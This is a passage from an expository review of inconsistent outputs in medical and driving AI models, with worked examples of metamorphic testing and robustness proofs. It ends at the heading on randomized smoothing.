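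The AI still ranked mammograms about as well as before. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen healthy case, was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. The scores had shifted but mostly kept their order, so the AUC stayed the same while a fixed threshold produced too many recalls. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

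Neither study strictly measured a flip rate, because each compared different women on the old and new equipment. Some of the difference could therefore come from who attended. The London study found large swings from week to week, and the human readers' recall rates also changed. But the patients are very unlikely to have changed enough to explain a tripling.

Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, avoided this difficulty by running the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations through two versions of one product, Transpara. The newer version gave a high risk score to 93.5% of the 737 cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. So the risk category of at least 47 women with cancer depended on which version was used, and they would have benefited from the newer one.

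Some products are less sensitive to equipment. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) tested another AI on UK mammograms from three makes of scanner. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it caught, ranged only from 76.9% to 79.9%, and its specificity from 89.2% to 89.9%. By contrast, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices and concluded, as their title states, that *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. Their data included only 130 cancers, or about 43 per device on average, so chance could account for a fair amount of any difference in sensitivity.

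The results probably differ because the products and the equipment differ. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that machines vary considerably across the UK, so a hospital can't safely assume that a threshold chosen elsewhere will suit its own scanner.

### Risk scores after retraining

Many hospital models estimate a risk, such as the chance that a patient will die within 30 days, from a few measurements. Miller and Blume's *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measures how much a single patient's result depends on which of many equally good models the developer ends up with.

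Researchers trained each type of model 100 times and applied all 100 versions to the same 10,000 test patients. In some experiments, they trained each version on a new sample of patients. In others, they changed only the random seed.

For each patient, they calculated the width of the range that contained the middle 95% of the 100 risk estimates. They also calculated the flip rate across all 4,950 pairs of versions, which is at most about 50%, when the versions split evenly between yes and no.

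Their most detailed results come from simulated patients. The researchers knew each patient's true risk because they had generated it. The threshold for a yes was a risk of about 53%. The table covers patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, and compares logistic regression, a simple statistical model with 6 adjustable numbers, to a neural network with 33,841.

| What changed between versions | Patients in training data | Logistic regression: range of estimates | Logistic regression: flip rate | Neural network: range of estimates | Neural network: flip rate |
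|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 500 | 26.0 points | 30.4% | 49.1 points | 39.8% |
| Training patients | 5,000 | 8.1 points | 10.4% | 15.4 points | 15.5% |
| Random seed only | 500 | 0 | 0% | 13.7 points | 6.2% |
| Random seed only | 5,000 | 0 | 0% | 9.3 points | 6.9% |

The two models had nearly the same average accuracy. When the training patients changed, logistic regression averaged 73.4% and the network 73.0% with 500 training patients, and both averaged 74.1% with 5,000. A hospital relying on the usual tests would have had no reason to prefer either model, even though the network's estimates for the same patient varied almost twice as much as logistic regression's.

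Miller and Blume describe the effect of the random seed as comparable to that of resampling the training data, but their figures support this only loosely. With 500 training patients, changing the seed produced a range of 13.7 points, while changing the patients produced a range of 49.1. With 5,000 patients, the ranges were closer, at 9.3 and 15.4 points. The seed affects the results, but having too little training data seems to affect them more.

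Many of the flips are also less serious than they look. If doctors set the treatment threshold where benefits and harms balance, a patient whose true risk is close to it should do about equally well with or without treatment. Flips do more harm when the true risk is far from the threshold, but those were less common. With 500 training patients, the network's flip rate was 12.7% for patients with a true risk of 30% to 40%, and 2.2% for those between 20% and 30%. For logistic regression, the rates were 2.6% and zero.

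Miller and Blume repeated the experiment on real data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which about 7% of patients died within 30 days. Neural networks again gave more variable estimates than logistic regression. But the estimates varied most for high-risk patients, well above the 7% classification threshold, so the classification often stayed the same. A doctor who reads the estimate rather than the classification would still see a different prognosis from one version of the model to another.

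A hospital normally installs one version, so neither the doctor nor the patient sees the other 99. The inconsistency becomes visible only if the developer retrains the model or the patient goes to another hospital.

### Repeated runs of medical language models

A patient can get a different answer from a language model by asking again, yet few medical studies check for this. *Multimodal large language models for oral lesion diagnosis* (Hassanein, Alkabazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies in which language models diagnosed mouth and jaw lesions, but gives agreement figures from only two. In one, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 each had moderate agreement for their main diagnosis, with a kappa of about 0.53. In the other, by Suárez and colleagues, GPT-4o's diagnoses from photographs agreed across runs 92% of the time but were right only 58% of the time.

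The repeated-run study by Shyr and colleagues used a far broader set of cases, including 518 exam questions and 90 real patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose illness earlier doctors could not identify. Answers about the real patients depended less on the wording of the prompt than answers to the exam questions did. The researchers suggest that the models had never seen these cases in training and so used more generic reasoning. If so, the steadier answers are not very reassuring. The study also did not check whether they were correct.

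Measuring the similarity of whole answers has a weakness too. Two long answers could share most of their reasoning, end in different diagnoses and still score as similar. Shyr and colleagues also used a measure based on the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. At each step they calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the probability of each of the 30 likeliest tokens. H is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one token and about 4.9 if it spreads it evenly over all 30. The score is 1 minus the average of H divided by 4.9, so a higher score means that the model was less undecided as it wrote. It does not directly compare one run with another. ChatGPT-4's one significant link between repeatability and correct diagnoses involved this score, under a prompt that asked for intuitive reasoning.

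### Rewording the patient's message

Triage is a harder test because patients describe the same problem in many ways. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study discussed here of how rewording affects triage. It drew 1,954 cases from posts by patients on a Reddit medical forum, messages from cancer patients with summaries written by GPT-4, short clinical scenarios, and exam-style questions. Rewriting these cases gave 6,232 scenarios in all.

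GPT-4o rewrote the text by swapping the patient's gender, removing any mention of gender, or making the tone more colourful or more uncertain. The changes were small. For example, it changed "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" to say that the patient's arms "really sometimes hurt". The researchers excluded cases in which gender was medically relevant, such as pregnancy, before changing it. They altered the tone only in the forum posts and cancer messages.

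Five models then answered three yes/no questions about each scenario: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. Each model answered three times, and the researchers took the majority answer to reduce random variation between runs. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years of experience, answered the same questions for 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each scenario, and none saw two versions of the same case. The researchers treated the physicians' majority answer on the original version as correct.

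A rewrite might accidentally change something medically relevant, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite. The last two columns below give the change in accuracy from that analysis, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite.

| Who answered | Accuracy on original cases | Change after rewriting, all three questions | Change after rewriting, in-person visit only |
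|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 | −6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 | −16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 | −12.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 | −0.2 |

Qwen and Llama had almost the same accuracy on the original cases, but Qwen's accuracy fell nearly four times as much when the cases were rewritten. The accuracy of MedGemma, a model built for medicine, barely changed, but it was the lowest on the original cases. Giving the most common answer to every question would have scored about 84% to 85%, well above both MedGemma and DeepSeek.

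These figures are net changes, so they probably understate how often the models changed their answers.

The models changed their answers on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. The table is not a fair comparison of physicians and models, however, because the analysis includes only cases where that majority did not change, which more or less guarantees that physicians look stable. This filter removed roughly 10% to 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite and the question. In some of the removed cases, the majority must have changed because different physicians read the two versions. In others, the rewrite may have altered the case.

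Two messages may not be medically equivalent even if physicians make the same recommendation for both. A doctor might reasonably ask more questions of a patient who sounds unsure about a symptom, but the yes/no format doesn't allow that. A machine rewrote the messages, and real anxious patients may write quite differently. The models tested are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which might do better.

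In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to 150 exam questions and compared six models' answers with and without it. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. This figure probably overestimates demographic bias, because some of the added sentences contradicted the case, for example by describing a 45-year-old in a question about a newborn. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the same question.

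### When people changed and models did not

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers complicates the idea that people judge more consistently than models. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 versions of clinical cases to four language models and 36 medical students, with three students reading each version. Changes in gender and tone affected the models more than the students, much as in the later study.

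Changing the format, by contrast, changed the students' recommendations but hardly affected the models' overall recommendations. The researchers had GPT-4 turn written cases into a conversation between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and then summarise what the patient had said. When students read the summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and recommended tests and other resources about 20% less often. They also agreed with each other less.

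The models' stability may not be a strength. The AI doctor asked only some of the possible questions, so the conversation and its summary may have left out symptoms that were in the original. If so, the students had good reason to change their answers, and the models should have changed theirs too. The students' changes would not count as output inconsistency. Another explanation the researchers consider is that language models are better than people at interpreting text written by language models.

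The models also had little room to vary their recommendations, because in the part of the study on gender and tone they almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources.

The result matters for hospitals that use AI to summarise patients' histories, because the summary may influence triage even when a person makes the decision. Testing only the model's own recommendations would not reveal this influence.

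### From a changed output to a harmed patient

Inconsistent outputs harm patients most directly by delaying care. A clinic that relied on the cervical model and took only the photograph that scored 0.01 would have sent home a woman with precancerous lesions. In triage, the equivalent error is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain once, in wording that leads it to advise staying at home, cannot know that another wording would have produced different advice.

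Changed outputs can also lead to needless visits and tests. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting the message often made this worse. In the London screening study, the AI would initially have flagged 123 of every 1,000 women for recall at the second service, compared with 53 for the first human reader. Not all of the extra women would have come back for tests, since UK screening uses two readers and a panel can settle their disagreements. But the panel would have had more work, and some healthy women would probably have had an anxious wait.

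Misplaced trust makes both problems harder to catch. Scores of 0.01 and 0.98 both look confident, and the doctor normally sees only one of them. A language model can also write a fluent justification for whichever recommendation it gives. But a doctor who has seen a tool contradict itself may start to ignore it, even when it is right.

It is unclear how often any of this happens in practice. None of the studies above reports a patient harmed by an inconsistent output, but this is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because the studies could not easily have detected it. The imaging and screening studies used real patients' images, but the researchers either ran the models on stored images or withheld the outputs from the people making decisions. In the triage studies, no one received care based on a model's answer, and the researchers did not test whether a doctor working with the model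 would have noticed a bad recommendation.

Much of the evidence about language models also comes from partly or wholly invented patients. Only 888 of the 6,232 scenarios in *Sense and Sensitivity*, about 14%, began as posts on the Reddit forum, and most of those were machine-made rewrites. Critics of a study of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health have similarly argued that its test conditions did not match real use. Trials of AI in breast screening follow real patients, but trials that compare outcomes between groups do not usually show whether a changed output caused a particular missed cancer.

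To trace a patient's injury to inconsistency, an investigator would need the original input and the exact version of the model and its settings. They would then need to run the model again on the same input, or on a slightly different image, to see whether the output changed. With only a record of the wrong answer, the error would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

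## The case for testing whether related outputs agree

Developers can compare a model's outputs on thousands of related inputs before release, rather than waiting until someone is injured. Many software testers see this as the most practical way to find faults in a machine learning model.

The argument for testing whether related outputs agree starts from the test oracle problem. A test oracle is anything that decides whether an output is correct, such as a list of expected answers. *MANGO* (Valle and Arrieta, 2026) describes the problem as the difficulty of making that decision automatically. For a steering model, somebody would have to work out the right angle for every image, and several angles may be equally safe. Some tasks have an automatic check, but it can be crude. According to Valle and Arrieta, robot benchmarks usually check only the final state of the scene, so every kind of failed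 attempt gets the same result.

Testers often know how two outputs should relate even when they don't know what either should be. For example, they can expect a driving model to choose about the same steering angle for a bend under a blue sky as under a grey one, without knowing the exact angle. Two very different angles reveal a fault without anyone labelling the images. Because labelling is slow and expensive, testers can try far more situations this way.

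### How a metamorphic test works

A metamorphic relation is a rule saying how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Testers used such rules on ordinary software long before they applied them to driving. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, give the example of a program that calculates sines. A tester who knows no sines at all can still check that the program gives the same answer for x and x + 2π. They write the general form as:

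if ir(x₁, x₂), then or(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here *f* is the system under test, *ir* is the required relation between the two inputs, and *or* is the expected relation between the two outputs. If the inputs satisfy *ir* but the outputs do not satisfy *or*, the system has violated the relation.

For a steering model, the test has four steps:

1. Choose a relation, such as "rain should not change the steering angle".
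2. Transform an input, for example by adding rain to an image recorded in clear weather.
3. Run the model on both versions.
4. Compare the two angles, and report a violation if they differ by more than a set tolerance.

The right relation for the first step depends on the output being tested. Adding rain is reasonable for testing steering but bad for testing speed. Some relations require the output to change in a particular way. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which tests cars that share sensor data with each other, inserts an extra vehicle into a scene. The system should then detect everything it detected before, plus the new vehicle.

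Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, applied the four steps to steering models. They trained an image generator on frames from YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to add that weather to footage recorded in sunshine. They counted inconsistent predictions as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

IB = Σ f(|M(i) − M(τ(i))| > ε)

M(i) is the model's steering angle for image i, τ(i) is the same image with different weather, and ε is the tolerance. The function f equals 1 if the steering angles for i and τ(i) differ by more than ε and 0 otherwise, and Σ sums f over all the images. The table shows the calculation for four invented pairs of angles, where positive and negative numbers represent opposite directions.

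| Pair | Angle in clear weather | Angle in rain | Difference | Counts when ε = 10° | Counts when ε = 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2° | 5° | 3° | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −4° | 8° | 12° | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0° | −18° | 18° | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10° | −15° | 25° | 1 | 1 |
| IB | | | | 3 | 1 |

The flip rate is 75% with the first tolerance and 25% with the second, although the model and the images are the same. Neither tolerance is obviously wrong, since a difference of 12° may be trivial at walking pace and fatal on a motorway. Pair 1 passes under both tolerances, and it would still pass if the road bent sharply and the correct angle were 20°, because the formula doesn't include the correct angle.

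### Early tests of steering models

A tester can also give the same input to several models that do the same job, and treat disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. This is called differential testing. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) used it on 15 models, including three for steering. They calculated which small changes to an image would push one model's output away from the others', and kept changing the image that way until the models disagreed. They allowed only realistic changes, such as different lighting. One model correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right, toward the guardrail, when the same image was slightly darker.

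From 2,000 starting images per model, Pei and colleagues found between 1,720 and 1,930 inputs on which a steering model disagreed with the others. Their method altered each image to cause disagreement, so these counts are not failure rates. They show how easily someone looking for disagreements could find them in models of that period.

Differential testing misses any mistake that all the models share. Pei and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much because developers usually build their models independently. That seems a little optimistic for models that learn from the same public driving data, as theirs did. The method also works less well when the models are very similar. When two models for reading handwritten digits differed by one of their 60,000 training examples, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

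*DeepTest* (2017) needed only one model at a time. It changed the brightness, contrast, position, rotation and sharpness of road images, or added artificial fog and rain, and tested three models from a competition run by the online school Udacity. Requiring identical steering angles would have produced too many false alarms, so the researchers used a looser rule:

(human driver's angle − model's angle on the changed image)² ≤ λ × MSE

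MSE is the model's average squared error on the unchanged images, and λ sets the tolerance. A model that was already inaccurate therefore gets more leeway. The rule still needs a label, the recorded human angle, for each original image, but one label can serve for many altered versions. The table gives the number of faults across the three models. The simple changes are those other than fog and rain, applied one at a time.

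| λ | Faults in fog | Faults in rain | Faults after simple changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 23,391 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 | 330 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 | 3 |

Almost all the faults from simple changes disappear as the tolerance grows, but nearly a third of the fog faults remain. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast. In artificial rain, the model Autumn gave 5,279 inconsistent predictions with a tolerance of 10° and the same number with 40°. Chauffeur's count fell from 710 to 71 over the same range, and Rwightman's from 656 to zero. Autumn clearly had a serious problem with these images, whatever the right tolerance is. For the other two, whether there is much of a problem depends on the tolerance, so a single fault count is hard to interpret without results for other tolerances.

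Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the Udacity competition, so a developer who chose a model by that ranking would have picked one of the less consistent ones. These models are long out of date, and their fault counts are weak evidence about the cars on the road in 2026, but current work still uses the same basic methods.

### Corruption benchmarks and medical stress tests

A corruption benchmark is a fixed set of test images degraded in standard ways, typically with noise, blur, fog or altered contrast at several strengths. Every developer uses the same images, which makes models easy to compare. Each degraded image keeps the label of the original, so developers can measure lost accuracy as well as changed outputs.

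*DeepTest* reports that the mean squared error of one steering model, Epoch, rose from 0.10 on ordinary images to 0.18 in artificial fog. The researchers then retrained the model with some of the foggy and rainy images, and its error on the remaining foggy images fell to 0.10. The retraining probably improved the model, but the model had learned from the same kind of artificial fog that the test used, so its new score is weaker evidence of how well it would handle real fog. Scores on any public benchmark can become weaker evidence in the same way once developers start training for it.

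In medicine, testers usually call this kind of check a stress test. They rotate, crop or brighten an image and see whether the diagnosis changes. Young, Fernandez and colleagues built models that distinguished melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists did (*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence models*, 2021). The researchers then rotated and mirrored the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast.

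In one set of 101 lesions from patients referred for remote diagnosis, these changes altered the result for 16. Across all the test sets, the share of lesions affected ranged from 6.5% to 22%. The changes moved the estimated probability of melanoma by a median of only 1.4 percentage points, so many of the affected lesions probably already scored close to the threshold. This surprised the researchers, who had used the same kinds of changes during training. They explained that a model can train on only some of the infinitely many ways to rotate an image.

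Cropping, which Young and colleagues did not test, needs more care because a crop can cut off the edge of a lesion. An irregular edge is one sign of melanoma, so a different output might then be reasonable.

They also compared real photographs of the same lesion from the same visit. Of the 79 lesions in the remote-diagnosis set with more than one photograph, 24 (30%) got conflicting results, about twice the rate for the artificial changes. The two groups of lesions were not identical, but the higher rate suggests that rotating and brightening an image doesn't reproduce everything that changes when a person takes a second picture, such as distance and angle. A clinic that can take repeat photographs should probably test with those too.

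### Searching for violations

Simulated driving tests are slow, and most random changes to a scene reveal nothing. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats testing as a search problem. Each test combines a driving scene with a change to it, such as a pedestrian on a clear day and then in fog, and is scored by how badly the system violates the expected relation between its outputs. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the highest-scoring scenes and changes, recombines them, alters them slightly and tries again. In a simulator, this method found more severe and more varied violations than simpler methods did. Experts who reviewed them judged most to be real safety risks.

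A severe violation is less convincing if the tester had to distort the input heavily to get it. Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, look for small changes that alter the output a lot. They measure the total size of the changes to an image as:

size = Σ |θ − θₙ| / θₘₐₓ

For each change, θ is the chosen setting, θₙ is the setting that leaves the image unchanged, and θₘₐₓ is the largest deviation the test allows. Rotating an image by 3° when the limit is 5° and shifting it by 2% when the limit is 3% gives 3/5 + 2/3 ≈ 1.27. The researchers tried the method on 30 underwater images with two older vision-language models. The search did better than random testing overall, but random testing did better on some images.

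The 2025 method by Yousefizadeh and colleagues applies the same idea to software updates. It searches for scenes in which the old and new versions of a driving system differ most in how badly they violate a relation. A test like this might have caught the school-bus fault that Waymo introduced with an update, but only if the search had included stopped school buses and a rule that the car must keep waiting while the bus's signals are on.

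### Relations drawn from traffic rules

People wrote the relations in most of these tests by hand, which limits how many there are. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models to derive them from traffic rules, 38 from Germany and 72 from California. Each relation names a type of road, a change to the scene and the expected response. For example, a car approaching an intersection should slow down if a red light appears. Three experts in metamorphic testing agreed that the relations matched the rules for 93% of the German set and 94% of the Californian set.

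A vision-language model then described each driving scene, and the system chose a relation that suited the scene. Other models edited the image and turned it into a short video. Finally, the researchers ran the original and edited versions through six driving models they had trained to predict speed and steering.

Editing the scene was harder than writing the rule. Only 41% of the German tests and 48% of the Californian tests passed automatic validity checks, mainly because the intended change often did not show up properly in the image. Newer editing tools would probably do better. Between 9% and 28% of the tests revealed a violation, depending on the driving model and the country. For all six models in both countries, this was more than a set of nine handwritten relations found.

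A higher violation rate supports the method only if the violations are real faults, since badly written rules would also produce many violations. Liang and colleagues therefore asked 15 licensed drivers to judge a sample. The results were mixed, and they bear on the main objection to this kind of testing.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models also control robot arms, which are easier to test than cars. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five such models in simulation, using two robots and four tasks such as picking up an apple. They started with 1,864 successful runs and applied five changes to each, which gave 9,320 pairs of runs.

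Three of the changes should have left the robot's path about the same: replacing "pick" with a synonym such as "grab", placing an irrelevant object away from the target, and altering the brightness. The other two, adding "don't" to the instruction and moving the target, should have changed it. The researchers compared paths using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, neither turning back, this distance is the shortest leash that would let both finish.

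The study used three tolerances and also ran the benchmark's usual check of whether the robot had reached its goal. That check flagged 4,295 of the changed runs. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

| Tolerance | Runs that violated a relation | Share of all runs | Goal check failed, among violations | Goal check failed, among other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 | 77% | 51% | 30% |
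| 0.2 m | 4,510 | 48% | 56% | 37% |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 | 25% | 62% | 41% |

The alarming figures in the third column reveal very little about the robots, because Valle and colleagues had set the tolerances at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. If every relation had required the same path, about 80%, 50% and 20% of runs would have exceeded these tolerances, however good the robots were.

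The last two columns are more useful. At every tolerance, a run that violated a relation was about 20 percentage points more likely to fail the goal check than one that did not. Violations therefore help predict failure, but far from perfectly. With the middle tolerance, the robot still reached its goal in 44% of the runs that violated a relation.

Some of those runs were still bad. Two experts described the failures in a sample of 192 runs, half flagged by the goal check and half by the relations. The relations often exposed collisions, jerky movement and needlessly long paths, while the goal check mostly caught unfinished tasks and steps in the wrong order. For example, a robot can reach its goal of picking up an apple but knock over a glass while doing so, a failure most owners would want to know about. Adding an irrelevant object caused violations most often, which is worrying for robots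 meant to work in cluttered homes.

### When a violation is not a fault

The main objection to metamorphic testing is that many violations do not matter. A robot may take a different path that is just as good, and a steering angle may change by a harmless amount. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* reports that requiring exact equality produces many false positives, because detected positions vary slightly between runs.

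Testers usually respond by setting a tolerance, though *DeepTest* acknowledges that a tight tolerance produces false alarms and a loose one misses faults. A tolerance is easier to defend if it has some basis outside the test. Testers can run the unchanged input several times and treat only differences larger than the variation between those runs as violations. They can also base the tolerance on the physical task, such as how far a car can drift before it leaves its lane.

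The relation itself can also be wrong. One of Liang and colleagues' rules required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h speed limit sign appears, which makes no sense if the car is already driving at 40. Another required a car to keep its current speed when a green light appears, so a stationary car would have to stay where it was. The researchers therefore apply each rule only to scenes that suit it. For example, they use the speed limit rule only when the car is going too fast.

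Filters can also remove real faults. For simple changes, *DeepTest* counted faults only if the model's average error under that change stayed close to its error on the original images. This was meant to exclude changes such as large rotations, which alter the correct steering angle. But if a model steers badly on every blurred image, its average error under blur rises, and the filter would exclude those faults too.

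Human review is the most direct check, but it gives quite different results depending on who does it. *DeepTest* counted 6,339 faults with λ = 5, and its own team judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false positives in a manual review that the paper calls subjective and approximate. In Liang and colleagues' study, ordinary drivers watched the edited videos and said whether the model's speed and steering were reasonable. The table gives the share of all judged cases in each category.

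| | Drivers saw a problem | Drivers saw no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers' judgments matched the relations' results in 66.2% of cases. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.32. The drivers saw no problem in a third of the violations (14.8 of 44.1 percentage points), and the relations missed 39% of the cases in which drivers saw a problem (19.0 of 48.3 percentage points).

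This does not show that the relations were wrong each time, because the drivers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa of 0.25), so no set of rules could have matched them all. In one disputed case, the edited scene contained snow and the model kept its speed. The relation required it to slow down, but the drivers thought the speed was safe. In another, the model satisfied the relation by slowing for a red light, but the drivers expected it to stop.

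It seems best to treat a violation as a reason to review the case, and to give the violation more weight when the relation is hard to dispute. Few doctors would argue that turning a photograph upside down can change whether a mole is cancerous. But how much a car should slow down in light snow is a matter of opinion, and many violations of such a rule may mostly reflect differences in driving style.

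### What a passed test suite shows

If a model passes every test, its outputs agree within the chosen tolerance for the inputs and changes the tester tried. The tests are easy to repeat after every update, and they can rule out some obvious faults, such as turning toward a guardrail because an image is darker. Some of the checks can also run while the system is in use.

A model can pass a consistency test and still be wrong. Young and colleagues classed some lesions as "consistently wrong" because the model misdiagnosed them in every version of the image. On those lesions, the model would pass a test checking only whether the output changed. A loosely worded relation can also miss errors. The Waymo car that slowed for floodwater but still drove in would have satisfied a rule that required it only to slow down for deep water.

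It is also hard to know when a model has been tested enough. Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test input activates. This measure is more demanding than the usual one for software, the share of lines of code that the tests run. Running their models on ten random images executed every line of code but activated at most a third of the neurons. But high neuron coverage can still be easy to reach. In *DeepTest*, 100 ordinary road images activated 97% of the neurons in the largest part of the Rambo model, yet the same model later produced 4,112 of the 4,448 fog faults counted with λ = 5.

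*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that developers often use metamorphic tests without other methods, although surveys recommend combining several. Combining them would help with shared mistakes and badly chosen relations, but every method that runs examples leaves some inputs untried. Yousaf and colleagues allow six kinds of change to an image. Only ten settings for each would give a million versions of a single photograph, and a fault could still lie between two of the settings.

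## The case for mathematical proof of stable outputs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Its supporters argue that a safety-critical model needs a proof that covers every input in a region, because tests always leave some inputs untried.

Interest in proofs of stable outputs grew because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a model change its output. Researchers showed in 2013 that accurate image classifiers were vulnerable to them. Corruption benchmarks can easily miss adversarial examples because random noise seldom alters an input in the way needed to change the output. Developers proposed many defences, but some that had passed their developers' tests failed when other people searched harder for adversarial examples. A proof would rule out adversarial examples among the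 inputs it covers.

### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that every input within a set distance of a given input receives the same output. For a model f, an input x and a distance ε, it requires:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, so every pixel may change at once, each by up to ε. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often write ε as a fraction of 255. For example, ε = 2/255 allows changes of up to two steps in either direction.

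Such a proof covers only inputs within ε of one particular input. A car's camera keeps producing new images, and a proof about a stored test image doesn't apply to those that are farther away. Like a passed consistency test, the proof also doesn't show that the output is correct. A useful model can't be locally robust everywhere, because if it has more than one possible output, it must switch between them somewhere, and it won't be robust at inputs right next to the switch.

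### A proof worked by hand

The simplest way to prove local robustness is interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of a network could take. Consider a tiny network with two inputs:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a car brakes when the output y is positive. At x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, y is 0.3. We want to know whether y stays positive when each input can vary by 0.1 up or down, so that x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.

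- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
- x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7.
- Both are always positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0.3 and 0.7.
- y lies between 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1 and 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7.

The lower bound is negative, so this calculation proves neither that the car will always brake nor that it could fail to. y can reach −0.1 only if h₁ is at its minimum, which requires x₁ = 0.9, and h₂ is at its maximum, which requires x₁ = 1.1. Interval bounds include this impossible combination because they are computed separately for h₁ and h₂.

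A better method tracks how each part depends on the inputs. Since ReLU changes nothing in this region, y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.3, which simplifies to 1.3 − 2x₂. With x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, y must lie between 0.1 and 0.5, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

### Branch and bound

The calculation becomes harder when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative. Suppose the same network receives x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and each can again vary by 0.1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 then range from −0.1 to 0.3. Interval bounds put y between 0 and 0.6, so they narrowly fail to prove that y is positive.

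Branch and bound splits the problem into cases in which each ReLU's behaviour is fixed, then calculates bounds for each case.

| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Formula for y | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1.3 − 2x₂ | 0.1 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.3 + x₁ − x₂ | 0.3 |
| Negative | Positive | 1.3 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the third row, x₁ is smaller than x₂, which is at most 0.6, so their sum is at most 1.2. Every case has a positive lower bound, which completes the proof.

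With n undecided ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, so 50 of them could produce about a quadrillion. Verification tools try to avoid most of the splitting. They first enclose each ReLU between straight lines. In this example, that is enough to show that y is at least 0.075 without splitting any ReLU into cases. If the bound is too loose, the tools split one ReLU, recalculate, and split again only where the proof still fails. They can stop early if they find a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the property.

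### Randomized smoothing

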